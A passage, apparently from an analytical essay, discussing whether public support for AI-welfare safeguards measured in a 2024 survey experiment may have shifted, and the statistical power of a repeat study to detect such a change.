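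The last case is also realistic, because the vignette's safeguards protect the model. The incidents involved AI systems harming others, and someone newly afraid of AI may consider protecting it from pain irrelevant but might care much more than before about human-safety safeguards, which the experiment did not test.

A poll on the speed of AI can't show which of these cases is true, and none of the polls here reports what AI researchers think. Only a repeat of the experiment could show whether the effect has changed, and the change would have to be large to be detected. If the benefit of announcing safeguards really had risen from 0.21 to 0.48 points, a repeat with as many US adults as in 2024 would detect the increase only about a third of the time. Even with an unlimited new sample, the chance would be about 60%, because the noise in the 2024 results would remain.
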